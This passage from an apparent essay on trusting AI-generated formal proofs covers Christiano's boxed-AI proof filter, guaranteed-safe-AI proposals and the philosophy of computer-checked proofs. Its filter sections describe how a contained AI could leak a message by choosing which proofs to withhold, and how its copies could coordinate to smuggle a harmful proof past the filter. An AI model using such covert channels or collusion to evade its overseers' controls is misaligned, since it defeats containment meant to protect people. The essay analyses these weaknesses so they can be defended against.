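People raised this worry in the comments on Christiano's post. One commenter, jimrandomh, replied that proof checkers free of bugs and exploits already existed. Another, jsteinhardt, settled on about one error per 10,000 lines as the standard for very good code. At that rate, an 8,000-line kernel, roughly the size of Lean's, would more likely than not contain an error. The kernel exploits of 2026 support jsteinhardt's more cautious view. To reduce the risk, operators can run several kernels in the enclosure, including a verified one, and release "yes" only if all of them accept.

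Another objection in the same thread was that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure filter impossible. This confuses finding proofs with checking them. Gödel's theorem implies that some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, but a checker only has to decide whether a given text is a valid proof.

Secrecy also removes one of the main advantages of a formal proof, which is that anyone can recheck it. The certificate has to stay inside the enclosure because it might contain a message from the AI, so outsiders must trust the people who run the enclosure and the kernels they chose.

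Most useful questions also have no suitable formal statement. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention whether a medical treatment will work, which someone has to settle by trying the treatment. A kernel could check a dose calculation, but not whether patients will recover. If people give that question to a learned judge, the judge can again approve a bad answer. If they ask the AI to write the formal statement, it can choose one that is easy to prove but doesn't capture what they wanted to know.

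Even a correct answer to the right formal question can serve a bad plan. Suppose a company asks whether a new circuit computes the same function as the old one, and the kernel accepts a proof that it does. The new circuit might still overheat, or the company might be using it in a weapon. Christiano gives a more extreme example, in which nearly every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity, so the AI would not have to seek out a harmful one.

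Finally, an AI can send information by withholding proofs. Suppose people ask for proofs of 1,000 statements over a year and the AI could prove 300 of them. By choosing which of those 300 proofs to withhold, it could send 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text. A reader would have to know the code, but another AI might work it out. Limiting the number of questions helps, as does starting a fresh copy of the AI for each one, provided that the copies do not cooperate.

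### Getting a proof out without a message

Sometimes people need the proof itself, for instance to learn a method from it. A theorem may have many valid proofs, so the AI could choose one whose wording carries a message. Christiano proposes removing this choice by extracting the shortest proof the AI can find and, among proofs of that length, the one that comes first alphabetically.

Suppose the AI can find three proofs, written in binary as 0110, 1011 and 1100, and that 1011 contains a harmful message. A new copy of the AI handles each question, and the filter reports only whether that copy supplied a proof that fits:

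1. The filter asks for a proof of length 1, then 2, then 3, and reports "no" each time. For length 4 it reports "yes".
2. It asks for a proof of length 4 that starts with 0, and reports "yes".
3. It asks for one that starts with 00 and reports "no", so the proof must start with 01.
4. It asks for one that starts with 010 and reports "no", so the proof must start with 011.
5. It asks for 0110 and reports "yes".

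The people now have the proof 0110 and never saw the proof with the message. This method takes about two questions per bit, which is far too many for a long proof.

Christiano also describes a shortcut that would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. About 40 questions determine the proof's length, because each one halves the range of possible lengths. The filter then adds random conditions, each of which about half of all proofs satisfy. If there are 1,024 valid proofs, ten such conditions will leave about one. Another 40 questions determine the right number of conditions. The last copy of the AI then sends a whole proof, but it has little or no choice about which one to send.

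Both methods assume that every copy tries to earn its own reward. In the example, the copy handling the second question could withhold 0110 and accept its punishment. The filter would report that no proof starts with 0, and honest answers to the remaining questions would lead to 1011, the proof with the message. Christiano first argued that no copy would make this sacrifice, because each cares more about its own release than about anything the others could achieve.

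Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that the copies could coordinate without communicating, because each could predict that the others, being in the same position, would settle on the same plan. jsteinhardt suggested that they might all aim for the first proof containing a harmful message. Christiano eventually agreed that his argument failed and added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

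The objection does not affect the kernel's guarantee, since 1011 is still a valid proof. But checking that a proof is correct does not control the other choices an AI makes in writing it. People who only need to know whether the theorem is true can avoid this problem by deleting the proof without reading it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The one-bit filter protects people by keeping the AI from acting. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to let AI systems act under a similar kind of check. A guaranteed safe system has three components:

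- A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states what must or must not happen.
- A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For example, a water tank has 100 litres of spare capacity, and the specification for its controller is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, water flows in at no more than 8 litres a minute, and the controller always opens a large drain within ten minutes. At most 80 litres can arrive before the drain opens, so a verifier can accept a proof that the controller is safe. If a burst pipe delivers 12 litres a minute, 120 litres can arrive in those ten minutes and overflow the tank, even though the proof is valid.

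Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the danger. If the model had allowed for 15 litres a minute, the verifier would have rejected this controller. They do not ask for a complete model of the world, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system.

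The world model is the most obvious target for critics. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe. Errors in observations, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions, and they can persist when the system updates itself. This conclusion is compatible with the proposal, which asks for cautious models and not merely accurate ones. But someone still has to show that the model is cautious enough, and a proof that takes the model as given cannot show that.

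A second difficulty is writing the specification. It came up in 2010, when Christiano suggested using an encrypted enclosure to obtain a provably friendly AI from a hostile one. A commenter thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly AI themselves. Christiano replied that the superintelligence could find the proof, but conceded that defining "friendly" in a formal language might be as hard as the original problem. This difficulty is serious for a specification such as "do no harm" but much smaller for "the tank never overflows".

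The proposal's best-known test is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple led it at first, and Nora Ammann now directs it. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business and safety-critical settings. Part of the programme was to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning this required.

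ARIA cancelled that part shortly before applications for its second phase closed. In an interview (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said he thought it more likely than not that no team would have passed the selection, and that he expected ordinary progress in frontier models to supply many of the needed abilities soon. These reasons concern the value of the research team, so the cancellation is not evidence that the verification method fails.

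Full world models that people can verify are still mostly a goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents them as a vision but cites work that achieves parts of it, such as learning a model whose error can be measured. ARIA has moved its effort to the programme's tools for modelling and verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers already write formal specifications for some programs and circuits.

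## What people can claim to know after an acceptance

Someone outside Christiano's sealed enclosure learns that an AI has proved a statement, but not how. People are in much the same position with a very long public proof, because nobody reads millions of lines of code. They may still believe the theorem, and philosophers ask what *warrant* they have for it, meaning what makes the belief reasonable rather than just lucky.

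A person can know that a theorem holds without knowing why. For example, a child can know that two odd numbers always have an even sum because a teacher said so, and later learn why by splitting each number of items into pairs and seeing that the two leftover items form another pair.

A person can also be entitled to rely on a result without knowing it. In July 2026, someone could have run Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of Nanoda on the Collatz "disproof", and both would have accepted it. That person would have followed the usual advice and had fair grounds for believing the conjecture false, but wouldn't have known it, because the proof only exploited bugs in the checkers.

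### Trust that comes from readers

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, recount the 1979 argument by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis that a theorem becomes reliable through a social process, in which people read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. They argued that formal proofs about programs cannot earn the same trust because they are too long and mechanical for anyone to treat this way.

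This is a fair description of ordinary mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs often have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. Over centuries, mathematicians have developed ways of finding them.

The main reply is that the social process can scrutinise the checker instead of each proof. Hardly anyone will read a given formal proof, but many people have read, tried to break and rewritten Lean's kernel, and every proof it accepts benefits from their work. This reply seems right about whether a proof is valid. But people who read proofs also simplify them, generalise them and notice when a definition is wrong, and checking the kernel doesn't do any of this.

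### Experiment or reasoning

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer's help. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) describes how they divided the work with the computer. They used mathematical reasoning to reduce the infinitely many possible maps to a finite list of configurations, at least one of which would have to appear in any smallest counterexample. The computer then confirmed that none of them can, so no counterexample exists.

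The computer proof of the four-color theorem involved 1,834 configurations and more than a month of computing. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, set out how philosophers responded. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof had brought experiment into mathematics. Anyone who believes the theorem because of the computer run relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true answers, a claim about equipment that pure reasoning cannot establish. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that the knowledge was empirical, but thought mathematics had always been empirical in some sense, so the proof was not philosophically new.

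In 1998 Tyler Burge denied that the premise is needed. Suppose a mathematician halfway through a proof remembers having proved a lemma that morning. She uses the lemma without first testing her memory and inferring the lemma from its good record, and Burge thinks she is entitled to unless she has a reason to distrust her memory. He allows people to accept a program's printout much as they accept a competent person's word. Appel and Haken's program did what they would have done by hand, and they knew how it worked. Their belief therefore rested on the mathematics the program carried out, so the belief was *a priori*, or justified without appeal to observation.

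Burge's entitlement lasts only as long as there is no reason for doubt. The soundness bugs of 2026 are a reason to doubt proofs, at least those from an AI that is rewarded for getting them accepted. A reader can address the doubt by updating the kernel and checking the proof with other kernels, but this means gathering evidence about software, as Tymoczko expected. Burge could reply that the evidence only removes the doubt and that the belief still rests on the proof. The reader should run the same checks either way, so the disagreement affects how to classify the belief more than whether to hold it.

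Duede and Davey extend Burge's view to AI. They argue that an opaque model's statement that a theorem is true cannot give people a priori knowledge of it, because nobody knows what procedure the model followed. But if the model also writes a proof and a transparent checker accepts it, people can know the theorem a priori, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

The checker has to be transparent to the people who rely on it, but most readers have never looked at a kernel and know how it works only from what others have told them. Someone who has studied the kernel and someone who hasn't can therefore believe the same theorem because of the same acceptance, but with different justifications.

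### What a proof cannot reach

James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a proof about a program cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do. Kallel and El Louadi explain that a formal proof relates formal objects to each other. Whether a formal object matches something in the world is a different kind of question. For example, a solver can show that two circuit designs are equivalent, but a chip built from one of them may still have a broken wire.

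A defender of program proofs can accept Fetzer's argument and guarantee only that the outputs will be right if the chip behaves as the design describes. Engineers rely on similar assumptions whenever they use mathematics to design a bridge. The argument limits what the seller of a verified program may promise, but the proof is still useful, because if the chip fails, engineers know to look for the fault in the manufacturing or the assumptions.

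Kallel and El Louadi apply the argument to the meaning of theorems. To check by machine that a Lean statement matches a mathematical question, someone would first have to write the question formally. It would then be unclear whether that version matched the original question, and only a person's judgement can end this regress.

Some judgements have much better support than others. Kallel and El Louadi examined ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The statements made up only 0.26% of the code, but they introduced 218 definitions of their own instead of using Mathlib's. According to the project's records, AI agents did the review.

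One of the ten is a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about infinite groups, and four weeks later people were still arguing about it. A critic claimed that the groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the Lean statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups have it, and a critic would have to find a fault in another definition or in the kernel. The acceptance should have narrowed the argument a good deal. But few people know both Lean and this area of mathematics, and some settled the matter for themselves by asking language models.

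### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%, the density of a grocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales then started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof, which his team completed in 2014 with HOL Light and Isabelle.

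Before Flyspeck, non-expert readers had to trust Hales and the referees. The referees' 99% described their confidence, not a measured error rate, and a doubter had no way to resolve the remaining 1%. After Flyspeck, a doubter could rerun the check without knowing any geometry.

Small doubts accumulate in mathematics because theorems depend on other theorems. If a result uses 100 earlier ones, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is about 37%.

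Some of the remaining doubt moved to the formal statement. Kallel and El Louadi describe two ways in which it differs from what a reader might expect. Hales deliberately chose a statement about spheres in a finite container, from which the usual statement about all of space follows by an informal argument. Scharf also noticed in 2017 that Hales bounds the density inside a ball of radius r by

π/√18 + c/r

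where the number c may be different for each arrangement. The intended statement has one c for all of them.

Whether c is the same for all arrangements or depends on the arrangement doesn't matter for the density over all of space, because c/r shrinks to zero as r grows either way. It does matter if someone wants a single radius at which every arrangement has a density below 75%. A large enough radius works if c is the same for all arrangements, but if c depends on the arrangement, the bound doesn't guarantee that such a radius exists. Referees reading the original proof could have made the same slip, but a reader of the formal version can find it in a short statement.

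Flyspeck did much less to explain why the conjecture is true, so a reader who wanted to understand that still had to study Hales's original argument.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. These zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out.

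Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that he added a four-page summary but no conventional written proof. Cutts estimates that reading the code at an ordinary pace would take one person more than 13 years of working days. Alpöge had said a written version would be over 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke and that the real length is 60,000 pages.

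A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct. It goes through Buzzard's four questions. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is exactly Mathlib's. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the proof.

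Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the full export.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Claude models wrote the checker con-leche, and an AI also contributed to the proof. This gives little reason to distrust the acceptance, because people wrote the official kernel and Nanoda, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude.

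A reader can therefore say that the hypothesis is true, and can use results that depend on it without stating it as an assumption. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis holds, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by less than (√x · ln x) / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. There are about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes up to 10⁴⁰, and the estimate is off by less than 3.7 × 10²⁰.

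However, nobody could yet explain the theorem. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Clay Mathematics Institute has so far withheld its $1 million prize for a solution. *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that formal verification alone does not satisfy the institute's rules, which also require that mathematicians understand the proof and that it gain broad acceptance.

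### Specification, regress and utility

In November 2026, DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument they had made with a coauthor in 1979. They were criticizing OpenAI's October manuscripts, but their three objections apply to any long machine-written proof, and the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of them.

The specification objection is that a formal definition may not capture the intended idea. By Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they found the definition that excludes such cases.

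This is a serious worry for Connes's conjecture, because its Lean statement introduces 22 definitions of its own. The worry is minor for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have long agreed on what the zeta function is, and people checked the Lean statement before there was a proof to defend. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but the Riemann proof refutes this.

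*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a reader need not trust what a language model proposes, because the kernel will reject an incorrect proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, there was no AI translation of the statement to trust either. The list in the regress objection is therefore too long, since it requires trust in the language model, the translation into Lean, the compiler, the kernel and so on without end.

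The compiler is a better example of this regress of trust. DeMillo and Lipton cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that reading a program's code is not enough to trust the program, because the tools that compile it may be corrupt. Checkers written in different languages reduce this risk, since an attacker would have to corrupt several sets of tools. The regress also arises outside software. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians have to trust one another when they use tools from areas in which they are not experts.

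DeMillo and Lipton add that one false lemma in a shared library would let people prove anything, so a single error could undermine the whole library. AI provers make this more pressing because they might find and use a contradiction that people would never notice. This risk justifies rechecking the library with several kernels, which now takes little compute for Mathlib, but it doesn't justify distrusting every theorem already in it.

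The utility objection is that an unreadable proof may be of little use even if the statement and the kernel are perfect. DeMillo and Lipton compare having such a proof to knowing the trillionth digit of π, and argue that a paper has practically no utility if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. They also doubt that proving a conjecture matters much, because mathematicians don't systematically go back and delete the "if" from results that assumed it.

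The objection goes too far in comparing an accepted proof to a distant digit of π. Hardly any other result depends on such a digit, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would let people use Schoenfeld's bound in calculations without assuming the hypothesis. The objection is right about understanding, though. Those who raise it suggest a practical test, which is to present one result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience. A kernel's acceptance doesn't help a speaker explain why the argument works.

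### Whether it deserves the name of proof

Much of the argument about the Riemann hypothesis is about what "proof" means. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Alpöge's code is a proof in essentially this sense, but Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish a proof written strictly in Hilbert's system.

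Others use the word "proof" for something people can follow. Cutts reports that a year before the result, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said he would not count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede say that proofs have historically been intelligible and shareable. A proof also gives reasons that don't depend on anyone's word, because in principle a person can check it alone.

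A Lean file does well on the last of these but lacks intelligibility. Someone who has read a kernel and run it on the file has not taken anyone's word that the proof is valid.

Duede co-wrote both the 2024 paper arguing that a transparent checker can give knowledge of a theorem nobody understands and the later essay calling the Riemann result an empty triumph. The two positions are compatible because people can know that the hypothesis is true, by the 2024 paper's standard, and still have gained little insight from the result, as the essay argues.

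In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, sets a stricter standard for knowledge. He believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and he does not consider himself to know a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Friedman borrows an example from the writer David Bessis. Someone who doubts that a straight line cannot cross a circle more than twice can try to picture a third crossing, and failing to do so is convincing. Friedman sees Lean as a mechanical version of this sceptical attitude and thinks its certificate is a poor substitute for the human one.

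"Appeal to authority" is accurate for most readers, who have not run a kernel and believe the Riemann hypothesis because the Lean community and Sutherland vouch for it. But this authority is unusual because anyone can repeat the check without asking the experts to explain themselves. By Friedman's standard, mathematicians also wouldn't know many of the theorems they use in their own papers. His standard works better for understanding a theorem than for knowing that it holds.

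People can come to understand a proof after it has been accepted. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which human experts had already made sense of by October. When an OpenAI model disproved a Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, five mathematicians published a short, readable version the same day. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and finding a theorem's right proof. Alpöge intends to work on a readable account of his own.

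Better formalisation could help too. Avigad and colleagues describe how the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. A team of mathematicians that was already working on the eight-dimensional case found that cleaning up the company's code wasn't worth the effort, so they threw it away and wrote their own, still with plenty of help from AI.

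Both versions give the same assurance that the theorem is true. But people who write a formal proof carefully often discover better definitions, which other mathematicians can build on. Avigad and colleagues want AI systems to check their reasoning against Lean as they work, using a large library that people can also read and explore. A formal proof in such a library could help explain a theorem as well as certify it.

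### Testimony, measurement or neither

If a colleague says a proof is right, she is giving testimony. She claims to have understood the proof, and she can be embarrassed if she is wrong. A thermometer's reading is a measurement, and people trust it because someone has tested thermometers of that kind.

A learned judge's "yes" is more like a measurement than testimony, because the grounds for believing it are the judge's test results. It resembles testimony in that it comes in sentences, often with reasons, and the judge will answer questions. But no person vouches for it unless someone reads the proof and confirms the verdict themselves.

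Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that classifies graphs by whether they can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake in testing, and it classifies every graph on a mathematician's list as four-colourable. They think this gives strong inductive grounds for belief but no a priori warrant, because nobody knows how the network reaches its answers. They draw on Burge's example of a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has been right often enough, it is reasonable to believe the next claim, but Duede and Davey would not call that belief mathematical knowledge.

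An AI judge's error rate depends on who produced the work, and authors can learn to fool the judge. In the earlier example with GPT-5, the same judge's acceptances were right 26% or 87% of the time, depending on how many of the submitted proofs were correct. An acceptance therefore has a known reliability only for a stated kind of work from a stated kind of author.

Even very high reliability might not be enough for knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million has a 99.9999% chance of losing, but many philosophers would deny that she knows she has lost until she hears the result. Yet people know the time from watches that are wrong more often than one time in a million. A plausible explanation is that a working watch responds to the time, whereas the odds would be the same whether or not her ticket had won.

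A learned judge can accept a proof because it has checked each step or because the proof has the style of good proofs. In the second case, it relies on style usually going with correctness, much as the crude rule relied on triangles and dashes. Two judges with the same error rate on a test could therefore give people different grounds for believing a proof, and the error rate alone would not show which judge had checked the steps.

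If a judge wrongly accepted only one proof in 10,000, and there were good evidence that it reached its verdicts by following the arguments, it would be reasonable to say that its users know most of the theorems whose proofs it accepts. They would know them in the way people know the date of the next eclipse from an almanac. No published test comes close to showing that a judge meets these conditions.

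Being entitled to rely on a judge takes less than knowing that its verdict is right, and it depends on what someone plans to do with the verdict. A judge whose acceptances are right three times in four is good enough for choosing which of ten papers to read first, but not for accepting a lemma that other mathematicians will build on.
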